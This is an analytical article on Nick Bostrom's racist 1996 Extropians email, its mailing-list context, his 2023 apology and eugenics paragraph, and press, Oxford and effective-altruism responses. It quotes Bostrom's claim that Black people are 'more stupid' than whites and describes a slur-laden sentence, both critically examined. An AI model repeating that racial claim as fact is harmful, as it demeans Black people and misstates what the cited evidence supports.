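# Nick Bostrom's 1996 Extropians email and his January 2023 apology

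## The Extropians list and the email of August 1996

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher known for his work on existential risk (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and for the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. His curriculum vitae, *Nick Bostrom—CV*, lists a doctorate at the London School of Economics from 1996 to 2000 and the directorship of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he founded in 2005 and led until it closed in 2024. In August 1996, as a 23-year-old student in London, he sent a racist email to an internet discussion list. He wrote that Black people are "more stupid" than white people, said he believed this, and spelled out a racial slur. In January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archive, he published the email himself with an apology, which also became controversial.

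The list was associated with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to extend human abilities and lifespan beyond their present limits. Bostrom's later work helped shape longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Much of the 2023 argument took place on EA's online forum.

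The Extropians were transhumanists with libertarian leanings. According to *The Extropian Creed*, a short history of the group, their magazine *Extropy* began in 1988 with a print run of 50 copies, and the email list followed in 1991. In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), Max More, president of the Extropy Institute, defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other good things. Extropians sought to increase it. Some members went on to be influential. *A Double Feature on the Extropians*, a post on the EA Forum, lists Bostrom among the prominent members, along with the economist Robin Hanson, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the cryptographer Hal Finney.

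Most of what Bostrom posted that summer had nothing to do with race. In *Re: The Great Filter* (1996) he commented on a draft by Hanson about why no alien civilisation is visible from Earth. In a message of early September he argued that a single malicious advanced AI could probably annihilate humanity within decades. He also expressed doubts about the list's contributors in *Re: >H Dilettantism* (1996), where he argued with himself, complaining that they made strong claims without even an undergraduate degree in the subject, then replying that this was a mailing list and not an academic journal.

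The list was unmoderated, and Bostrom later recalled it as very noisy. In August 1996, however, More judged its signal-to-noise ratio much better than that of a rival transhumanist list, with "far fewer nasty fights" (*Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*). By October the list had written rules, included in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe*, which called for a high and polite level of discussion and warned subscribers that their posts would go into a public archive. In early August, More (1996) had told a subscriber in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?* that no archive existed for the list's first five years and that the current one had started a couple of weeks before. The public archive was therefore about a month old when Bostrom's email went into it.

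### A quarrel about giving offence

The thread grew out of a debate on HotWired, the website of *Wired* magazine, in which Extropians were taking part. One of them, David Musick, had told readers there that they could keep their limitations if they wished, but that these would ultimately "cost you your existence". On 20 August a list member, Douglas Houts, objected that the line sounded threatening and would drive away people who might otherwise be persuaded. More (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #27*, agreed. He wrote that he understood what Musick meant, but that the wording would put up mental barriers, and that the old accusation that Extropians were a cult had already resurfaced on the site.

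Musick answered the next day that he had done it on purpose. *Re: My offensive post to the Thread in BrainTennis* (1996) describes a two-step method that he said his father had often used on him. The first step is to offend people, so that they care about the question and look for flaws in what was said. The second is to talk them down with calm, agreeable posts that make the same point. He thought people absorbed ideas more deeply this way than through dry academic discussion. He added that the trick could not make people believe anything they did not find rational.

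On 22 August he refined the position in *Offending People's Minds* (1996), the post that gave the thread its name. The offence he meant was stating an idea bluntly, so that it causes an "intellectual offense" and the listener has to think to rebut it. He did not mean personal insult or ridicule, which close minds. He admitted that the line between intellectual and emotional offence was not clear-cut.

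Sarah Marr, another subscriber, challenged that admission in a first reply to Musick. Marr (1996) argued that listeners who can take a blunt statement as an intellectual challenge would also have listened to a sound argument put politely, so offending them is unnecessary. Everyone else, she argued, will react emotionally, so offending them is counterproductive. She allowed that a small group might take offence in the intellectual way Musick hoped for, but she believed that clear, inoffensive argument could eventually persuade all of them too. In any case, she thought the collateral damage would outweigh the gain. She suggested arousing curiosity instead, by telling people enough to make them ask questions and then supplying the answers. The thread also had digressions, including a message from Sunah Cherwin (1996) about the difficulty of speaking E-Prime, a form of English without the verb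 "to be".

### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom joined the discussion on 23 or 24 August with *Re: Offending People's Minds*, addressed to Musick (Bostrom, 1996). He began by saying that he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of thinking and speaking, and that "the more counterintuitive and repugnant a formulation, the more it appeals to me", provided that it was "logically correct". His example was "Blacks are more stupid than whites", a sentence he said he liked and thought true.

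The proviso about logic does not support the example, which is an empirical claim about people that logic alone could not make correct. Bostrom seems to have seen this, because a few lines later he supplied what he took to be the evidence. From what he had read, he thought it probable that Black people had a lower average IQ than "mankind in general" and that IQ was highly correlated with what we ordinarily mean by "smart" and "stupid". He added that he might be wrong about the facts. This explanation makes a weaker claim than the original sentence. It concerns an average, while the sentence can easily be read as a remark about every Black person, and it compares Black people with humanity as a whole rather than with white people. It also assumes that a gap in test scores between groups measures a gap in what "stupid" refers to, which does not follow from a correlation between scores and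 cleverness among individuals.

Between the example and the gloss, Bostrom wrote that he had begun to believe he would not have much success with most people if he talked like this, because they would think he was a "racist". He defined a racist as someone who dislikes Black people and thinks it fair to treat them badly, and said that he did neither. By that definition, a person who bears a racial group no ill will can believe almost anything about its abilities without being a racist.

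Bostrom then wrote that, for most people, the example sentence seemed to be synonymous with a second one, which he put on its own line. The second sentence declared hatred for Black people, used the n-word and ended in four exclamation marks. He was illustrating how he imagined listeners would mishear him, not asserting the sentence himself, but he chose to write out the slur when his point did not require it.

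Bostrom ended with advice for Musick. He said that he and many others on the list would welcome provocative objectivity, but that it might be a less effective way to communicate with people "out there". He thought it "laudable" to accustom people to "the offensiveness of truth", but warned Musick to expect some personal damage. He mentioned no harm to anyone but the speaker.

In the email, Bostrom made a claim about average scores and used the word "stupid" to describe the difference, but he did not say why the averages might differ. He did not mention genes, heredity or eugenics, which commonly means programmes to improve a population by controlling who reproduces.

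Race and IQ were in the news at the time. *The Bell Curve* (1994), by the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray, had set off a long public controversy over its treatment of test score differences between American racial groups. A commenter in the forum thread *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email* places the email just after the height of that controversy. Also in 1996, a task force of the American Psychological Association reported on what was known about intelligence, and an anonymous comment under another EA Forum post, *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive*, quotes its findings. African Americans had long scored about 15 points lower on average than white Americans, and neither obvious flaws in the tests nor differences in socioeconomic status simply explained the gap. Cultural explanations had little direct evidence so far,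 and a genetic explanation had none. "At present, no one knows what causes this differential," the task force concluded. These findings give some support to a claim about average scores in the United States, but none to a claim about Black people everywhere, which is what Bostrom's wording amounts to.

### The replies, and Bostrom's answers

The members who objected did so mostly over language and tactics. Marr (1996), replying to the email itself, found its opening sentence incoherent because it claimed pure objectivity while relishing repugnance, a subjective feeling that the speaker means to produce. She wrote that "stupid" is a highly emotive word and that it was naive to expect people not to hear contempt in it. In her words, "Objectiveness is just as much defined by communication method as communication content." She also thought that Bostrom had understated the damage. Recalling Musick's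 post on HotWired, she feared for Extropianism as a whole, not only for the speaker's reputation. She did not address the claim about IQ.

In the same thread, Fred Moulton (1996) declined to discuss whether getting people used to offensive truths was laudable, but said that using Bostrom's sentence as an example of a "truth" was "at best confusing". He suggested that people looking for examples of offensive truths might choose ones that were about themselves, more rigorous and less ambiguous.

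Bostrom held to his position in the replies that survive. When Marr remarked that "stupid" is emotive, he answered "Exactly" and suggested that the connotation might wear off if people used the word as though it carried no emotion, in a message Marr (1996) quoted on 25 August. Marr doubted this, arguing that gay people had been able to reclaim "queer" because they applied it to themselves, and that "stupid" could lose its sting only if people who considered themselves stupid took it up. Marr thought that if others used it, however carefully they qualified it, it would sound like a sentence that begins "I'm not homophobic but".

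On 26 August Bostrom tried again, suggesting that there was perhaps more hope for the sentence about race than for the word by itself. He thought an educator might help many people understand the difference between his first example and his second, which contained the slur. Marr (1996) replied on 28 August that there was no reason for optimism, because it is perfectly reasonable for a listener to connect the two sentences as long as "stupid" keeps its negative connotations. This was the best objection in the thread, since Bostrom's whole complaint had been that such listeners were making a mistake.

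Cherwin had meanwhile pointed out that Bostrom could pick a more precise word. In a reply of 26 August, Bostrom (1996) conceded that a "dry technical vocabulary" was available, but said he was reluctant to use it because "emotionally contaminated words" take the place of argument in public and private debate. He would hate to honour that habit by giving up the most expressive part of his language. This defence of the word as expressive differs from the one in the email, where he had presented the blunt sentence as the objective one.

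Bostrom's last known contribution to the exchange dates from 30 August. He asked his correspondent to consider a group made up of the two of them and every human being with an IQ below 85. He wrote that they would both admit this group is stupid and feel no worse for it. In parentheses, he asked whether people had perhaps taken "Blacks are..." to mean "All blacks are...". The thought experiment does show that a statement about a group's average need not insult each member. But nobody has ever been judged by belonging to the group Bostrom invented, whereas people are judged by their race all the time. Forste (1996) replied on 31 August that the ambiguity Bostrom had raised in parentheses was "precisely the point at issue". Eric Watt Forste did not object to trying to free statistical statements about human psychology from their emotional baggage. However, he thought anyone sincere about it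 would have to speak very carefully at all times or be overwhelmed by misunderstandings, and he doubted that the benefits were worth the trouble.

### Whether he apologised within 24 hours

In *Apology for an Old Email* (2023), Bostrom wrote that he had apologised for the email "within 24 hours". A search of part of the 1996 archive found no such apology, but he may have posted it in a message that the search did not reach, or sent it privately.

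The time of the email is uncertain. Its header gives 15:53 GMT on 24 August, but two replies have earlier timestamps. Marr's, which quotes the email and its stated time, is stamped some 19 hours before it, and Moulton's about ten hours before it. A clock running a day fast at Bostrom's end would explain both, and would put the email on 23 August. This affects whether his answer to Marr about "stupid", dated 14:23 GMT on 25 August, fell within the period he later named. By the headers, he sent it 22 and a half hours after the email, within that period. If the email went out on 23 August and the answer's date is right, the period had already ended.

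The two sentences Marr quoted from that answer defend the word, though she may have left out others. His messages of 26 and 30 August still defend the example sentence or the vocabulary, which would be odd if he had apologised for the whole email a few days before. It would be less odd if he had apologised only for the slur, since none of the known follow-ups defends his use of it. Neither Marr nor Forste mentioned an apology in their later replies, but both were answering particular points and had no need to.

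Some of Bostrom's later defenders accepted his account; the anonymous commenter who quoted the task force described a person who "apologises at once". It may still be possible to check the account because, according to Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, a repository on the code-sharing site GitHub holds an archive of the list from 1996 to 2003.

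## How the apology came to be published, and what it says

Émile Torres, a philosopher who called themself a longtermist until about 2019 and has since become a fierce critic of the movement, came across the email some time in 2022. They described this in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics*, the first of a series of articles they had been preparing on longtermism and eugenics. Torres was unsure whether the email was authentic, so they wrote to everyone in the thread, and one person confirmed that Bostrom had sent it. They also wrote to Anders Sandberg, whom they had known for years through conferences on existential risk. Sandberg was one of Bostrom's closest colleagues. He was a fellow Swede and Extropian who had joined FHI in January 2006, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025), a book chapter on the institute. Sandberg suggested the email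 was probably authentic and then, in Torres's words, "apparently" alerted Bostrom.

The apology is dated 9 January 2023. On 11 January, Sandberg linked to it on Twitter and defended Bostrom, and the public argument began.

Torres is the only source for the discovery, the letters to the thread's participants and the exchange with Sandberg. Torres used the word "apparently" because the claim that Sandberg then warned Bostrom was a guess. Torres had written to everyone in the thread, so any of them could have warned him instead. Bostrom confirmed only that he had "caught wind" of somebody digging through the list's archives. He didn't name that person or whoever had told him.

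Bostrom and Torres also differ on how the email was found. Bostrom described somebody hunting for embarrassing material to spread, while Torres said they "happened to come across" it. Torres did plan to use it, but as background in an article mainly about Bostrom's later writing. Bostrom was therefore right to expect it to become public. By publishing first, he chose the date and the framing, but Torres thought he had also drawn more attention to the email than their article would have.

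### The opening and the repudiation

Bostrom began with three paragraphs about the list and his reasons for writing. He recalled a forum that mixed occasional interesting ideas with much that was silly, mistaken or offensive, and admitted he had posted some of each. He thought it would probably have been best if all of it had been "buried and forgotten". But he feared that people would pick out the most offensive pieces, frame them maliciously and use them in "smear campaigns". To get ahead of this, he wanted to "clean out my own closet" and dispose of "the very worst of the worst" among his posts. In these paragraphs he discussed only the harm that old posts might do to the people who wrote them.

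He then reproduced the email, explaining in one sentence that the thread had been about offensive content and offensive styles of communication. He left the slur unredacted, as The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing ‘Disgusting’ N-Word Mass Email* pointed out. He did not include the replies or his own later messages, in which he spent another week defending the example sentence and the word "stupid". The document seems to have been written in a hurry, since it has "tread" for "thread" and a stray "and" in the last paragraph.

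Below the email, Bostrom wrote in bold that he completely repudiated "this disgusting email", that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now", and that the use of a racial slur was "repulsive". He apologised "unreservedly" and said he had also apologised within 24 hours at the time. The surviving messages do not show whether he had.

### Unequal conditions, charities and genes

Bostrom then described his actual views. He wrote that provocative communication styles have a place, "but not like this!" He also wrote that it is deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrients and basic health care leads to unequal social outcomes, "including sometimes disparities in skills and cognitive capacity", and called this a "huge moral travesty".

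Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* summarised the passage as saying that differences in cognitive capacity exist but are due to unequal access. Bostrom made the weaker claim that deprivation sometimes produces such disparities, and he did not mention race in the passage.

To show that he cared about the problem, he said he had given "many thousands of pounds" over the years to organisations working on it, and named six. The SCI Foundation treats parasitic worm infections, and the Iodine Global Network works against iodine deficiency, which can impair a child's brain development. GiveDirectly sends cash to people in extreme poverty, BasicNeeds works on mental health, and the Christian Blind Mission helps people with disabilities. The Black Health Alliance, a Canadian charity, is the only one of the six that focuses on Black people. He did not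 say how much he had given to each, or when.

The passage on genetics is only three sentences long. Bostrom asked whether genes contribute to differences between groups in cognitive abilities, and replied that this was not his area of expertise and that he had no particular interest in it. He would leave it to people with more relevant knowledge to debate whether "epigenetic or genetic factors play any role" in addition to environmental ones. (Epigenetic factors are chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence.)

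Taken literally, this is neutral about genetic causes. But by asking what else plays a role "in addition to environmental factors", Bostrom took for granted that there are some differences to explain, though he did not say between which groups or how large he thought they were. Torres mistakenly wrote in Truthdig that the email had expressed the view that Black people are less intelligent for genetic reasons. Bostrom first raised the question of genes in the apology, and he declined to answer it.

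His appeal to expertise is reasonable in itself, but in 1996 he was willing to give an opinion on racial averages "based on what I have read".

### What he withdrew

Setting the email beside the apology shows how much of the work the general repudiation has to do.

| What Bostrom wrote in 1996 | What he wrote about it in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A sentence containing the slur, to show how people would mishear him | Using the slur was "repulsive" |
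| The example sentence, that Black people are "more stupid" than white people | Nothing specific; only the general repudiation applies |
| The claim about average scores | Nothing specific; only the general repudiation applies |
| That IQ is highly correlated with what people mean by "smart" and "stupid" | Nothing specific; only the general repudiation applies |
| That repugnant formulations appealed to him if they were logically correct | Provocative styles have a place, "but not like this!" |
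| Nothing about the causes of any difference | Unequal conditions sometimes cause disparities; whether genes do is for others to debate |

Bostrom repudiated the whole email "completely", but the slur is the only part he singled out and condemned. The Daily Beast therefore observed that he had not explicitly apologised for the substance of what he said about IQ. He also set out his actual views, including views on cognitive differences, without saying whether he thought the claim about average scores was false. If he had only repudiated the email, a defender could fairly say that this covered every sentence in it.

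The words "then or now" make the apology's denial harder to accept. Only Bostrom knows what he believed in 2023, but the email is evidence of what he believed in 1996, and it fits the denial poorly. In it he said he thought the example sentence was true and added a note on the evidence, which someone who is only being provocative does not usually do. He was still explaining the sentence on 30 August. A lapse of memory is also unlikely, because he had the email in front of him when he wrote the apology.

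The phrase can be read in ways that make it true. Perhaps Bostrom meant that the email gave a false impression of his attitude, and that he had never felt contempt for Black people. He had already denied disliking them in the email itself, so on this reading the apology adds little and does not withdraw the claim about average scores. Or perhaps he meant that "more stupid" was a bad way of putting a belief about test averages. This is plausible, since his own explanation in the email was milder than the sentence it explained, but it would still not withdraw the belief. If he meant instead that he had never believed any of it, he withdrew everything but contradicted what he wrote in 1996.

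### Eugenics

The longest paragraph of the apology is about eugenics. Bostrom asked whether he supported it and answered, "No, not as the term is commonly understood." He wrote that some of the worst atrocities of the last century were committed with eugenic justifications and racist rationalisations. He then said that academic bioethicists sometimes use the word in a much broader sense, and referred readers to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Eugenics* (2014).

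The June 2022 version of the entry covers both senses. Eugenics as most people understand it began with Francis Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, who wanted to improve "human stock" by managing who had children with whom. His followers encouraged people with traits they valued to reproduce, and in the United States they held contests at county fairs where judges assessed families much as they would livestock. They also discouraged or forcibly prevented other people from reproducing. American states sterilised women they classed as "feeble-minded" until the late 1970s, and Nazi Germany went on to mass murder. Ideas about race were present throughout the movement.

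In the broader sense, the word also covers choices parents make for themselves. Bostrom's example was the view that people undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) should have access to genetic screening. The clinic fertilises eggs outside the body and tests a few cells from each embryo, and the parents decide which to implant. Bostrom noted that such screening is established practice in many countries, including the United States and Britain.

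Some philosophers do use the word this way, and Bostrom did not invent the usage to soften it. They defend what they call "liberal" eugenics, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy they point to several differences from the old kind. Parents make the decisions instead of the state, they aim at the good of the child or the family rather than the nation, and they may act on different ideas of a good life. The defenders also say that the science has improved, and the philosopher Nicholas Agar calls the old movement's views on race and intelligence "hopelessly wrong".

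Critics reply that many private choices can have the same result as a public policy. Disability scholars in particular argue that parents who select against a trait because society treats people with it badly may strengthen that prejudice. Other critics fear that expensive techniques will widen the gap between rich and poor, or that voluntary eugenics will become coercive again. The distinction between the two senses therefore explains what Bostrom was denying, but it does not show that eugenics in the broader sense is harmless. Bostrom did not claim that it was, and wrote that the issues involved "many complex moral considerations" which no single word or slogan could capture.

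His own position went further than his example. He supported some uses and opposed others, and broadly favoured "wide parental choice", including for some "enhancements" rather than "therapies", to the extent that this distinction makes sense. Philosophers who draw the distinction usually define disease as a harmful departure from the normal functioning of the species, so an enhancement would improve some other trait, such as memory, height or intelligence. The main argument for letting parents choose such traits is that they can matter to a person's life as much as some diseases do.

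Philosophers who accept this still disagree about how far parents may or must go. Agar would allow only changes that benefit the child whatever plan of life the child later adopts, and he doubts that an IQ of about 160 is obviously better for a child than a more moderate one. Julian Savulescu has argued that parents who are already testing embryos have a moral duty, though not a legal one, to pick the one with the best prospects. Bostrom wrote about what parents should be free to do, without mentioning a duty or naming any use he opposed.

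He cited three of his own papers and an edited volume, *Human Enhancement*. His references date the four works from 2005 to 2011. The best known of the papers, on the "reversal test", describes a way to detect status quo bias. If people think it would be bad to raise a trait such as intelligence, and also bad to lower it, they should explain why the present level is the best one. The dates fit Ough's account that FHI was mainly concerned with the ethics of human enhancement in its early years and had largely wound that work down by the early 2010s.

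Bostrom offered the four works only as examples. Two others, which Torres discussed in Truthdig, are closer to what a critic would mean by eugenics. According to Torres, a 2014 paper on selecting embryos for intelligence argued that picking the best embryos, deriving new embryos from them through stem cells and repeating this ten times could raise IQ by up to 130 points. In a 2002 article, Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures" among existential risks, meaning that less intellectually talented people might have more children and humanity would become less intelligent over time. As Vice noted, he added that this might never happen, either because the trend might not hold or because genetic engineering would let parents have more intelligent children.

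In an endnote, Torres wrote that many people had been puzzled to find eugenics in an apology for a racist email, and suggested that Bostrom had raised it because of Torres's own forthcoming articles on longtermism and eugenics. If this is right, Bostrom was answering an accusation that his readers had not yet seen. That would explain the paragraph well, but it assumes that he knew what the articles were about, and Torres did not say that they had told Sandberg this. Bostrom could also have expected the accusation without knowing about the articles, since the AI researcher Timnit Gebru had repeatedly described longtermism on Twitter as rooted in eugenics, and he had published on enhancement for years.

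Whatever the reason, the order of the paragraphs worked against Bostrom. The apology went straight from a question about genetic differences between groups to a defence of genetic selection by parents. He did not point out that the two are logically separate. Parents who choose among their own embryos are comparing potential siblings, and the case for letting them do so does not depend on any claim about racial averages.

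He ended by asking supporters and opponents of genetic medicine and enhancement for "open-minded and thoughtful engagement" with the arguments instead of name-calling and sloganeering. In the same sentence he grouped his own "idiotic and offensive" email with the name-calling and apologised for it again, "truly and sincerely". An excerpt from Oxford University's August 2023 finding now appears below his signature.

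## How the press reported it and what institutions said

Press coverage began on 12 January 2023, the day after Sandberg linked to the apology on Twitter. The Daily Beast was probably first. It labelled its report an exclusive and included a statement from Oxford University that other outlets later quoted. Vice published a report by Matthew Gault and Jordan Pearson the same day, without a statement from Oxford. Neither outlet mentioned the other, so the order is not certain.

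The Daily Beast focused on Bostrom's fame and his use of a slur. Under a headline about Bostrom admitting to an "N-Word Mass Email", it introduced him through the simulation argument and existential risk, without mentioning longtermism or EA. It quoted most of the email, including his remark that he might be wrong about the facts. It reported that he had not expressly apologised for his remarks about IQ, but it left out the apology's passage on eugenics and the one where he raised the question of genetic causes and declined to answer it.

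The College Fix, an American campus news site, retold the Daily Beast's report more mildly. The word "questioned" in its headline, *Oxford professor apologizes for 1996 email that questioned black IQs*, is a euphemism, since Bostrom had made an assertion about Black people's intelligence. The site also quoted the email at length but left out his remark about the facts.

Gault and Pearson wrote about longtermism as a movement. They called Bostrom its "father" and mentioned his interest in "dysgenic pressures" in their second paragraph, before describing the apology. They then discussed Elon Musk, who had called longtermism a "close match" to his own philosophy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who had professed longtermist beliefs. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had collapsed two months earlier, and American prosecutors had charged him with fraud.

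Neither man had anything to do with the email. Vice mentioned them to show how widely Bostrom's ideas had spread. Daily Nous, a news site for academic philosophers, discussed why the email was newsworthy under the headline "Why a Philosopher's Racist Email from 26 Years Ago is News Today". Bostrom's later influence is a good reason to report the email, but it does not make a message he wrote as a student in 1996 evidence of what longtermists believe.

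### Checking Vice against the documents

Vice quoted the email accurately and correctly explained why Bostrom had written out the slur, but it was less reliable on other points. In its headline, Vice called the Extropians list a "90s Philosophy Listserv", which suggests academics discussing their subject, although the article itself described the list as an early gathering place for transhumanists.

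Vice's more serious mistake was to omit Bostrom's "sometimes" and report that he attributed cognitive differences to unequal access. Vice then correctly reported that he left the question of genetic contributors to others. This is inconsistent with the first claim, because attributing the differences to unequal access would have left others no question to debate.

While Vice made Bostrom sound surer than he was that the environment explains the differences, The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, made him sound readier to assert a racial gap. It reported that the apology claimed there might be a disparity in cognitive capacity between white and Black people, but Bostrom named no races in that passage. He deserves some of the blame for this, because he was apologising for a remark about race and moved on to "disparities" and "groups" without saying which groups he meant.

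Vice also misreported the paragraph on eugenics. It said that Bostrom had gone off on a tangent about therapeutic eugenics meant to enhance the human race, but he contrasted therapies with enhancements and was discussing what parents may choose for their own children, not how to improve humanity. Vice also said that he had linked to five papers on the subject. It seems to have counted the links, three of which lead to his papers, one to an edited book and one to an encyclopedia entry.

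### The "dysgenic" passage of 2002

The passage Vice quoted comes from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), which sorts existential risks into four classes. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly. In a "crunch", humanity survives but can never become posthuman. In a "shriek", it reaches a posthuman stage but realises only a small part of what would be possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

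"Dysgenic" pressures were one of 19 risks that Bostrom named, and he classed them as a "crunch". He argued that an advanced society may need a large enough share of intellectually talented people, and that in some places people with greater intellectual achievements seemed to be having fewer children. If this went on for long enough, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species", for which he made up a Latin name meaning "lover of many offspring". He did not mention race, cite a source for the claim about fertility, or say which places he had in mind. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that differences in achievement between individuals are partly genetic, since otherwise evolution would have nothing to select.

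He then gave three reasons to doubt that any of this would matter:

- IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, a pattern known as the Flynn effect, although researchers had not settled whether people had really gained in important intellectual functions.
- Genetic engineering would soon let parents give their children genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and longevity.
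- Human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot before it had any significant effect.

Vice gave loose versions of the first two reasons but left out the third. If the third reason is right, the risk is negligible whatever happens to fertility or test scores.

Vice also left out how little weight Bostrom gave to this class of risks. He judged a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let the possibility "play a dominant role in our thinking", though he said crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. The slowness of evolution is reassuring only if technology moves faster. He also wrote that he had tried to order the risks in each class by probability, and he put dysgenic pressures third of the four named crunches, behind resource depletion and a static world order but ahead of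 the possibility that the technology proves too difficult.

Vice was therefore right that Bostrom listed the risk, but it gave the idea more prominence than he did. A critic can still object to the passage, because the fear that the wrong people are having too many children drove the old eugenics movement, and one of Bostrom's answers to it was genetic selection by parents. But the passage compares individuals, not races, so it is weak evidence about whether he still believed in 2002 what he had written about Black people in 1996.

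### Oxford's students and Oxford's statements

*Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, was the fullest of the early reports. It quoted the word "sometimes" and the passage on genes from the apology, and noted that the original email did not appear to mention eugenics. Cherwell was also the only one of these outlets to interview students.

Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year philosophy, politics and economics student, told the paper that it was already hard to arrive at an institution "where we know we are a minority". She said the email had "tainted" her time at Oxford and hoped the university would act. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a third-year classics student who described herself as a Black philosophy student, said it terrified her that someone who might have taught her "would casually suggest that my race makes me less intelligent". She thought the philosophy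 department was protecting Bostrom more than its Black students.

Strictly, Bostrom had written about an average without saying what caused it, so he had made no claim about Ogunnoiki. But he had written "Blacks are more stupid than whites", and Marr had told him in 1996 that listeners could reasonably hear contempt in such a sentence. Bostrom's email had warned Musick only about harm to the speaker, while the two students described harm to the people spoken about.

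Oxford first responded through a spokesperson, who told the Daily Beast that the university and the Faculty of Philosophy were investigating, and that the university condemned "in the strongest terms possible" the views Bostrom had expressed "in his communications". The spokesperson said that neither the content nor the language was in line with Oxford's commitment to diversity and equality. The university condemned the views before it had finished investigating, and it went further than Bostrom, who had specifically condemned only the slur. The plural "communications" leaves it unclear whether the university was also condemning anything in the apology.

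The Philosophy Faculty Board published its own statement on 13 January, without naming Bostrom. The Board first said that the faculty "does not moderate opinions expressed by its members" but expects certain standards of behaviour and has no room for hate speech. It then rejected the views that had come to light in a member's "historic email and their recent apology", and the "abhorrent language" in which he had originally expressed them.

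The Board could consistently do both, since a faculty can reject an opinion without forbidding anyone to hold it. But it explicitly named the apology as one of the places where the views had come to light, and it did not identify which views in the apology it meant. In the apology, Bostrom said that he repudiated the email, had no expertise on genetic causes and favoured wide parental choice in genetic screening. A philosophy faculty would hardly reject support for parental choice as beyond discussion, so the Board perhaps meant the claim about average scores, which he had not specifically withdrawn.

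According to Cherwell, the Board's chair repeated the statement in an email to all philosophy students, told them where to find welfare support, and said that the university's Race Equality Task Force would inform the faculty's further work. The faculty also planned to invite students to a meeting about racial equity and inclusion later in the term.

### The Centre for Effective Altruism

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the EA movement, had condemned Bostrom the day before the Board did. Shakeel Hashim, who handled its communications, posted the one-paragraph *CEA statement on Nick Bostrom's email* (2023) on the EA Forum. CEA said that EA rests on "the core belief that all people count equally". It condemned Bostrom's "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words", and rejected both his racist language and what it called the "callous discussion" of ideas that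 had harmed Black people. The statement did not link to the email or the apology.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied the next morning that few things CEA had produced had made him feel as badly represented. He could not tell whether CEA was condemning the email or the apology. He suspected it was being vague on purpose, because criticising the apology would anger the many EAs who, like him, found its claims quite reasonable, while endorsing it would anger the public. He also objected that the statement spoke for CEA's employees and for the movement, when he was confident that many of the employees disagreed with it. He argued that organisations do not have beliefs, so anyone with something to say should say it as an individual.

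Habryka's third objection was that "all people count equally" is not a core belief of EA. He argued that health economists who measure benefits in years of healthy life give more weight to saving the young than the old, and that some beings may be able to suffer more than others. He did think that people matter about equally, but only because human minds happen to be similar.

Another commenter, Amber Dawn, made the stronger argument. She read the phrase to mean that one person's wellbeing is no more important than another's. On that reading, saving a young person can take priority because that person stands to lose more, even though the young don't count for more. CEA's introductory essay, which the statement linked to, explained the phrase similarly, as giving everyone's interests equal weight. Habryka correctly replied that this still leaves open how much different minds can gain or lose,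 but a difference in average IQ between groups would not by itself show any difference in how much their members can suffer.

CEA opened with a declaration of equality, implying that Bostrom rejected equality, which he had never denied. In the email, he said he did not think it fair to treat Black people badly.

Hashim conceded this in a reply on 20 January. He wrote that the statement was a reaction to the 1996 email and that it had not occurred to him that anyone might find this ambiguous. He agreed that a link would have made it clearer. He had drafted the paragraph as a quotation for journalists and now thought that using it to address the community had been a mistake. He had included the sentence about equality because he feared that people would read the email and conclude that EA was racist. He apologised for the sloppiness, and CEA edited its introductory essay to clarify what it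 meant by "count equally". He did not rewrite the statement, so readers have to find his reply in the comments to learn what it referred to.

He did not directly answer the charge of speaking for others. A commenter said that CEA's media policy barred employees from discussing controversial issues without permission from its leaders, including Hashim. If so, the people Habryka thought the statement misrepresented were not really free to speak for themselves, which was the alternative he had proposed.

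Some readers welcomed the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) statement. One, who donated to charity but did not belong to the movement, commented that silence would have looked like tacit approval, given Bostrom's standing. Another commenter replied that EA had spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping poor people, mostly in Africa, and that this was better evidence of its attitudes than one man's email. The first reader answered that people can believe a race is inferior and still send it aid. This is a good reply, and it also applies to Bostrom's own list of charities. Others complained that CEA had not mentioned the email's age, the thread's subject or either of the apologies Bostrom said he had made.

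### Later retellings

Writers soon began using the episode to illustrate broader arguments. On 24 January, The Editorial Board's *Nick Bostrom’s perfect congruence with bigotry* (2023) presented the apology as proof that racism and philanthropy can happily coexist. It described Bostrom as a leading philosopher of charitable giving, though that was never his main subject, and dated the email to 1995 rather than 1996.

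The Guardian returned to the matter after FHI closed on 16 April 2024. *'Eugenics on steroids'* (Anthony, 2024) refers in its title to the institute's "toxic and contested legacy" and discusses the email as part of why that legacy was disputed. Andrew Anthony wrote that the apology had done little to placate Bostrom's critics, because Bostrom had failed to withdraw his central claim about race and intelligence and seemed to partly defend eugenics. This largely matches the documents, but it omits Bostrom's general repudiation of the email, which could generously be read as covering the claim.

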